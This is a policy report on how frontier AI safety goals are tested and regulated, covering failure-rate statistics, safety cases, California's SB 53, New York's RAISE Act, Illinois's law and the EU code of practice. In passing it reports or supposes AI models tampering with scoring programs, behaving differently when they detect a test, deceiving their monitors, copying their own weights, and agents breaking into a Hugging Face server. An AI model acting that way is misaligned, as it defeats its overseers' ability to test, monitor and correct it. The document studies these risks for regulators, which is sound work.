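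A duty of reasonable care covers every route to harm because it doesn't list specific ones. Coglianese and Crum say that a broad, binding principle such as this works much like liability after the fact. An injured person might have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which could be hard because models often behave in ways that nobody expected. The court would also have to decide whether to blame the developer, the company that adapted the model, or the user.

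Officials can check compliance with a general duty before an accident, though, since British offshore operators must defend their safety cases before they start operating. Whether officials can check a goal in advance therefore depends on who must submit evidence and when, as well as on how the goal is worded.

### What thirty thousand clean trials would show

Suppose the regulator requires that a model's safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to misuse it. How many attempts without a failure would a tester need to show that the model meets this requirement?

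If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one attempt produces no failure is 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts produce none is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs so many attempts that a system failing at rate p would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign:

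n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 |

If the tester sees no failures, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single failure would raise the total from about 30,000 trials to about 47,400.

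Running 30,000 trials may take little work if each is a written question whose answer a program can mark. If each trial takes an expert an hour, they add up to about 17 years of full-time work. Tests that run for days would take far longer, so a regulator could probably demand this kind of proof for a filter on questions but not for an agent that works on its own for a week.

A low failure rate also doesn't guarantee a low number of failures. If people try to misuse the model a million times a year, about 100 attempts would succeed at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people could do with those 100 answers.

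### Attackers, updates and models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the attempts people will make after release, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions can fail for frontier AI.

Random testing can miss a weakness that an attacker could find. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the filters. A tester who tries 30,000 random phrasings has about a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker can learn from each refusal to search more effectively, then publish the phrasing so that everyone who copies it gets through. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that such weaknesses may persist despite extensive testing before release.

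The tester's own attempts may also be less varied than they look. If 30,000 prompts consist of 300 variations on each of 100 ideas, all the variations on one idea might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the prompts amount to only 100 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Developers often change a model after the test, or customers connect it to new tools. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a retrained model is in effect a new one. The regulator could require a repeat of the whole test after every change, which would be expensive, or only after important changes, but then someone has to decide which changes are important. Operators of offshore platforms face the same question about changes to a safety case, but AI models can change every few weeks, much more often than platforms do.

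Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness, because a model may be able to do more than the tester gets it to do. Experts can sometimes get much better results from a model with better instructions, extra tools or further training. Schuett and colleagues think developers have a large advantage in this, since they know which techniques work on their own models. A government laboratory could therefore test carefully and still underestimate the danger. The developer could test more thoroughly, but it has less reason than the government to want an alarming result.

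The last problem is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did. Extra trials wouldn't help, because even three million clean results would only show how the model behaves when it detects a test. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use. But they can't let a model take part in a real attack to see whether it would, so tests will always differ somewhat from real conditions.

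### How scoring rules move a result

A model's score can depend on how testers count, even when they agree on what the model did. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model that always completed 28 of them and then got stuck would score 88% if testers counted steps and zero if they counted completed attacks. A score of zero could understate the risk, because a human criminal might be able to do the last four steps.

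The unit of measurement matters for safeguards as well. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, so it failed on 8.5%. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at that rate would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Astra would therefore meet a goal of "no more than 10% failures" if failures were counted per request, but would miss it if they were counted per attacker, with ten attempts each.

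Cheating is harder to score. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks, solves 50 as intended, and gets another 20 marked as correct by tampering with the scoring program. Its score is 50% if the tester counts the cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and about 63% if the tester leaves those tasks out. The 50% figure is probably the fairest for a customer who wants reliable software, but it could be badly misleading in a test of dangerous abilities, since a model that can break into the scoring program has shown the kind of skill the test is meant to detect.

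A regulator that sets a numerical standard has to specify the scoring rules before the test begins. Otherwise the developer can choose whichever way of counting favors it after seeing the results.

### Building a case from several kinds of evidence

No single test can show whether a developer has met a goal such as keeping the risk of a biological attack acceptably low, but a safety case can combine several tests. In a safety case, the developer makes one main claim, divides it into narrower claims, and provides evidence for each, with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

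For a model that customers use through the developer's website, the narrower claims might be these:

- **The filters refuse almost all requests for dangerous help.** The evidence would be attacks on the filters by outside experts.
- **When someone gets past the filters, staff notice and close the account in time.** The evidence would be drills with staff who don't know when a drill will happen.
- **Nobody outside the company can copy the weights.** The evidence would be attempts by a hired team to steal them.
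- **The developer will notice if one of these claims stops being true, and will withdraw the model.** The evidence would be monitoring records and a rehearsed withdrawal.

Dividing the claim can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose that the filters fail in at most 1 in 100 attempts, and that staff miss at most 1 in 20 of the people who get through. Both protections then fail together in at most 1 in 2,000 attempts. With no failures, it takes 299 trials to support the first figure with 95% confidence and 59 to support the second. Testing the complete system for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would take 5,990. (The combined result is a little less certain, because either figure could be wrong.)

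But the calculation is valid only if the staff are tested on requests that have already got past the filters. A disguise that fools the filters might also fool the staff, and if every such disguise did, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. And if the filters stopped all 299 attempts, the testers would have no successful disguises to use in the drills. They could weaken the filters to get some, but would then have to argue that these resemble disguises that would fool the filters at full strength.

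In a safety case, numbers typically support parts of the argument, and a reasoned judgement connects those parts. An official can ask about that judgement, demand another test, or reject the case.

### Where a safety case is weakest

The weakest part of a safety case is often the link between its evidence and its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case sketch that claims a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and offers evidence for this, but no argument connecting the two. If the model fails to carry out an attack in a test, that shows that these testers, with these tools, couldn't make it succeed. To conclude that there is no risk, the developer must also explain why nobody else could.

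A missing claim is even harder to notice. The example above doesn't cover an employee who helps an attacker or a model that acts on its own, so its main claim could be false even if every test in it were sound. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because the people who wrote it were looking for confirmation, and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could similarly become "paper safety", documents used merely to approve what a company has already decided to do. They report a related objection from the alignment researcher Greenblatt, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing a case for safety. A regulator could reduce the danger by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, though that team would need access to the evidence.

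Feakins and colleagues also object that most published work on AI safety cases focuses on the decision to release a finished model. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the model. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, supports their argument.

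Unlike aircraft engineers, who can explain why a wing will hold, AI developers can't yet trace most of a model's behaviour back to choices they made in training. Starting earlier would let them avoid some dangers, such as training data that teaches a model about weapons, but they would still depend on tests.

Another weakness is that the person who approves the model may not understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case is less reliable evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because AI tools can now write a convincing document and companies are in a hurry. They propose requiring the decision-maker to show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise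 it. The decision-maker should also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. The exercise exposed three problems of timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, the chance that the agent becomes more capable while the safety case is still in force, and the code already running in robots that customers have bought. A regulator could ask any developer about these practical problems. But the researchers have not yet tried their tests of understanding on a real decision-maker, so it is unclear whether the tests would catch someone who had merely prepared well.

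The robot company also needed information about the model it was buying. Barrett and colleagues note that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own safety cases, but frontier developers don't currently provide one.

### How specific to be, and who fills in the details

Regulators therefore have to decide how much of the goal to write down and how much to leave to judgement. Schuett and colleagues propose deciding this separately for each requirement, starting with how specific it can be made. A requirement can be more specific if experts understand the risk, know which behaviour would reduce it, and think that companies need legal certainty. Companies' incentives matter too, since a company that gains from a loose reading is likely to adopt one.

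The details could come from the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards. Schuett and colleagues would choose whoever has the expertise, can update the text quickly enough, and shares the public's interest in the result. A legislature should also be able to supervise the bodies it delegates to, especially if industry dominates them.

They applied these questions to nine safety practices. The table gives their conclusions for five of them.

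| Requirement | How specific for now | Who should supply the details |
|---|---|---|
| Have a company framework | Abstract | The companies, while a regulator oversees what they write |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Abstract | Mainly the companies, which know their own models best |
| Give information to the government | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
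| Protect the weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Let outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Regulators and standards bodies |

Schuett and colleagues compare this approach with the history of American nuclear regulation, which began with detailed rules and became more flexible from the 1990s. The detailed rules had been burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But nuclear officials started with more expertise than the industry, because the military developed the technology first. AI regulators have less expertise than the industry, which is a good reason not to start with detailed technical rules. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices to learn what they need.

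The proposal depends heavily on the assumption that judging a developer's practices is much easier than prescribing them. This is probably true of a filter or a lock, but less clearly true of a safety case, because omissions are hard to spot.

Their suggested principle, that developers must reduce risk to "an acceptable level", also leaves "acceptable" undefined. They think large companies can cope with this uncertainty. Outsiders would have more trouble, because they couldn't tell whether a developer had failed or the regulator had been lenient. Anterola and colleagues address part of this problem with common minimum standards and a shared way of measuring them, while letting any company be stricter.

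The two proposals can be combined. For biological weapons, for example, the law could require developers to keep the risk of helping a mass-casualty attack acceptably low and to defend a safety case before release. The regulator could add that the filters must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 expert attempts, and lower that limit as filters improve. A technical standard could specify what counts as an attempt, how different two attempts must be to count separately, and how to score a partly useful answer. A developer that met the limit would still have to explain why its safeguards were good enough against attacks the test left out.

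## What do US state laws add to frameworks that companies write?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the laws sets a standard that the framework must meet, such as a maximum failure rate for a model's filters, so each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. But the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules or misleading the public about them, and it receives reports that companies could previously keep private.

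In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee their developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed the less strict SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety law in the nation.

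### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers by size. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this exclusion for New York, which uses the same definition.

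A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Three follow the sequence in existing company frameworks, in which the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards when a model might cross one, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The other seven are the use of outside standards, third-party assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades its monitoring.

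The developer must describe its approach to each matter, but the approach does not have to be good. A company could probably satisfy the clause on third-party assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

The act is more specific about which disasters count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

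Information from a model doesn't count as a danger if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's model already gives the same answers, a point on which company frameworks differ.

A large developer must publish, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, it broke only its own promise. If it did the same today and was large enough to be covered, California's attorney general could sue.

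Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and they address a gap in rules that apply only at release, since a company may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

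### An invented company weakens a threshold

Suppose a company publishes this rule in March: "If beginners using a model can complete more than 20% of our biological weapons test, we will not release it until outside experts have tried for 500 hours to get past its filters and failed." In June, beginners using its new model complete 30% of the test. The experts would need two months to do their work, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

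Before SB 53, the company could have released the model anyway and accepted some bad publicity. It now has the following options.

| What the company does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model without the expert test | It has broken its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine. |
| Does the same, and reports that it followed the framework | It has also made a false statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation. |
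| Raises the threshold to 40%, publishes the new text with a reason, then releases the model | No violation, if the reason is honest. |
| Raises the threshold to 40%, releases the model, and publishes the change four weeks later | Unclear. The company has met the 30-day deadline, but the attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on the release date. |

A careful company would choose the third option. This would leave the model as dangerous as before, but the company would get what it wanted in June, on the same day and without legal consequences.

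The act requires a "justification" for a material change but doesn't say what counts as a good one. The main limit is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company wrote that new research showed the old threshold was too strict, when its own biologists had advised the opposite, the attorney general could treat the justification as misleading. The act would allow the company to say honestly that it would otherwise fall two months behind, even though that is a poor reason.

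The public still gets the old rule, the new rule, a date and the company's official justification. When xAI dropped the thresholds in its draft framework, it did not have to explain why. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the statute on timing because it doesn't allow the 30-day delay.

### Which incidents a company must report

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours.

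When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose staff see strong signs on 1 May that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and confirm it on 20 May. In those two states, the report would probably be due around 4 May. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 May, which would give it until 4 June.

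However, all three states define an incident narrowly and in almost the same way. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

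OpenAI's agents took control of at least one Hugging Face server in July 2026, but the break-in might not have been reportable under these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The deception category could apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and thereby shown the higher risk. An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill had a wider definition that would fit the break-in much better. It included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

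### Fines and protection for employees

California's law fines a large developer up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 was roughly $40 billion a year, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might lead to more than $1 million in fines. Even so, bad publicity and the lawsuit probably deter a company of that size more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large ones.

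Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. A rival, a customer or a member of the public who finds a breach can't.

Employees have a stronger position under SB 53. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These staff are also protected if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act allows a company to do dangerous things that its framework permits, so this second protection applies even when nobody has broken the law.

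If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except any director accused in a report. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger doesn't get this protection, though California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report a violation.

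### Three versions of one law

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the framework duties are nearly word for word the same but the dates, deadlines and officials differ. The table draws on California's statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) (which contains the current RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

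| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework in January 2028 |
| **Framework** | Describe the approach to ten matters | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten | Same as California |
| **Ordinary incident report** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
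| **Summaries on internal use** | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| **Who can sue for fines** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
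| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| **Whistleblower clauses** | Yes, with a right to sue | None | Yes, but no new right to sue |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes, of compliance |
| **Limit on the risk itself** | None | None | None |

The last row is the closest thing to a common policy. All three laws define a catastrophe, but none requires a developer to keep the chance of one below a set level, or even to reduce it as far as is reasonable. The legislatures of California and New York wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put this in the findings at the start of each act, not among the duties that the attorney general can enforce.

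Unlike an offshore safety case in Britain, a framework under these macro-means rules doesn't need an official's acceptance before the company releases a model.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have registered and paid a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. A registered developer may still run a model that it has itself rated as dangerous, if its framework permits this and it doesn't mislead anyone about the risk.

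New York's new office can also write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. It could require more detail in frameworks or a follow-up report after an incident. It probably can't set a maximum level of risk, because its power is to carry out the act, which contains no such limit.

### What New York's law lost before it took effect

The version of the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a substantive standard. It required large developers to have safeguards that prevented unreasonable risks of critical harm, and banned them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE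 Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban first among the differences between this bill and SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that technology companies had pressed for changes while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

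New York's final RAISE Act dropped both the ban on deployment and the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. A revenue test replaced the test based on computing, so fewer companies now have the full set of duties. The final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections found in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

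The amended act covers more disasters than the original, although it requires developers to do less to prevent them. Its definition of catastrophe now starts at more than 50 casualties instead of 100. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the original text would also have required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A material contribution is now enough.

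Under the ban in the original text, New York's attorney general could have asked a court whether OpenAI's release of Astra, a model with Critical cyber abilities, created an unreasonable risk, even if OpenAI had followed every line of its framework. Under the amended text, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI followed its framework and told the truth about it. That is easier than deciding what "unreasonable" means for a technology that few judges know well, but it matters much less to anyone the model might harm.

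### A document written for the law

OpenAI responded to these laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its stated purpose is to explain how OpenAI meets its regulatory obligations and to record its current processes for managing systemic risk. OpenAI named SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the announcement.

The document's coverage reflects its legal origins. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new document lists harmful manipulation as a risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI presumably included it for the European code. Blockport reports that the document defines systemic risk as a scenario with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which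 nearly matches California's wording. The laws have thus led OpenAI to state a far lower threshold for a disaster than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties, but not to state a limit on how likely a disaster may be.

OpenAI has two documents, and it is unclear which one it must legally follow. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". If SB 53 applies only to the governance document, OpenAI could abandon one of those extra practices without violating the law's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks.

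The attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework counts as a framework under SB 53 whatever OpenAI calls it, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A court would have to decide. The ban on misleading statements might apply either way, because it covers all of a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a company that wants to limit its legal exposure has a reason to put looser promises in the document it files under the law and firm promises in a different document.

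### The case for starting with disclosure

The main argument for this design is that legislators don't yet know what a good standard would be, and can use the law to find out. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The act requires all large developers to publish frameworks. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and developer. New York and Illinois have scheduled similar reports from 2028 and 2029.

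Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have since adopted most of it. The laws also provide for federal rules. In California and New York, officials can let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar clause covering its whole act, but the federal rule must also require independent audits.

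Events in 2026 make speed the better argument. A legislature that had copied OpenAI's 2025 framework into law would have copied its weak testing rules, which the Hugging Face break-in exposed. OpenAI could start revising its approach within weeks, but amending a statute usually takes longer, and the amendment might be out of date by the time it passed.

The states may not learn much from the reports, which weakens the argument from learning. The narrow definition of an incident excludes many near misses, which are the most useful evidence when disasters are rare. Reports on incidents and internal use are also exempt from public records laws, so outside researchers will see only the summaries. California's emergency office receives the reports but lacks the oversight of frameworks that Schuett and colleagues wanted a regulator to have.

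### The case against enforcing only the company's own words

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts the law as a first step towards transparency, but objects that a company could comply while saying in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. This probably overstates the problem, since a document with no thresholds and no safeguards would hardly count as protocols to mitigate risk. But a company that set very high thresholds and promised very weak safeguards would have little to fear.

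ARI also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market, and that officials cannot order an emergency response. ARI considered the RAISE bill better because it required reasonable protections, but a month later Hochul signed the act on terms that removed that requirement. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI, and a year later he recommended that the state set baseline standards.

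The most serious objection seems to be that fining companies for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to write vaguer ones. Suppose one company promises that ten outside experts will each spend 50 hours attacking a model's filters, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both stop after 480 hours in total, the second has almost certainly complied, but the first has broken its framework and could be fined, so its lawyers will probably suggest more flexible wording the next year.

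There is little evidence yet on whether companies respond this way. Anthropic replaced many of its specific requirements with looser ones less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for the change and covers its California duties in a separate document. Companies also have some reason to be precise, because customers and researchers can compare the published frameworks, and vague ones look worse in that comparison.

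New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" may help a little. The early print of the RAISE bill had a better remedy. It required enough specificity for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its protocol. Under that clause, the promise of "appropriate testing" would have been a violation. But the clause would not have stopped a company from making a precise but weak promise, such as xAI's limit, which allows lies in just under half of answers.

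## Which governments set AI safety goals themselves, and what has been proposed?

The European Union already imposes the kind of duty that New York removed from its RAISE Act. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A risk is systemic if it comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights.

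Article 55 doesn't state how much risk may remain. A company that lowered the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% would have mitigated the risk, but someone would still have to decide whether 1% was acceptable. The EU deals with that question mainly through a code of practice, under which companies decide how much risk is acceptable and officials can challenge their decisions.

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must comply with a European technical standard, once one exists, or persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own methods are adequate.

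### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They revised the text over nine months in response to comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. A company that signs agrees to the following process.

1. It writes a framework that is at least "state of the art", and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
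2. It lists the systemic risks its model could pose. Four must be on every list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It studies each risk by writing scenarios, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. It defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one.
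5. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, its tests missed some of the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take whatever steps are necessary, such as restricting or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. By the time it puts the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies going ahead. The report includes at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test.

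Under the fourth step, the developer defines acceptable risk. The code requires the developer to justify its criteria, but contains no number or level of harm to compare them with.

Still, the developer has less freedom than under California's law. It can't leave manipulation off its list, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It must also stop if a model fails its criteria, whereas California only requires it to follow whatever its framework says about stopping. xAI's tolerance for lies in just under half of answers is measurable, but xAI would have to justify it to the AI Office, which could dispute the justification.

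Security is the one area where the code comes close to setting a level itself. A company chooses which attackers it will defend against, but its choice must include a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also include insiders, a term that covers senior managers and even a model that tries to copy its own weights. Anthropic, which dropped sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, has signed the code and now has to explain to the AI Office how its security goal deals with them. (None of this applies to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.)

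The incident rules are also broader than those in the American states. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the description of a serious cybersecurity breach well, though it might not count as an incident in California.

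### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

Unlike a British offshore platform, an AI model doesn't need the regulator's acceptance before it goes into use. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can let the company submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that the company submits a shorter version first. By the time officials read the report and find a problem, customers will probably be using the model.

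They can then use the powers of the AI Act itself, which since 2 August 2026 have included demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the Commission's own evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can also require the company to reduce the risk. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. For a company with sales of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

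Suppose a company considers its model acceptable as long as fewer than half of beginners can use it to complete a test on biological weapons, but officials think the limit should be one in ten. The code sets no such limit, so officials would have to argue that the company's tier isn't "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Or they could test the model and show that it poses a serious risk, regardless of the company's tiers. Either way, officials have to make the argument, and the company, which has already submitted its own justification, can contest it in court.

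The EU is therefore somewhere between the two arrangements. The state has set a general duty and can overrule a company's judgement, but the company makes the first judgement and can usually act on it.

### Requests for information, and a dispute about testing

The AI Office has so far used the mildest of its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the largest companies had answered questions about their safeguards, use of outside testers and monitoring of models after release. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents they had had and which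 took place in Europe.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. However strict its goal, a regulator can't review a failure that nobody has noticed.

She also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation, but the legal texts are less strict. The European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and the code lets a company explain why it used no outside evaluator.

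Bloomberg reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may argue that the act didn't apply. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

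A Commission official has tried to reconcile the two. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The result is sensible, but the rule is awkward, because a company would learn that it had duties during a test only after the test had gone wrong. The Commission's position would be easier to defend for a model already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, since the exclusion covers only models that haven't reached the market.

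### Australia's plan and a British proposal

Australia's government wants to require more than publication but hasn't yet decided how much more. Its plan of 10 November 2026 would add to the duties on risk, security, evaluation and frameworks by requiring companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents and to respond to new standards as the technology changes. The duty on new standards may be the most important, because officials could use those standards to set specific safety goals without returning to parliament each time.

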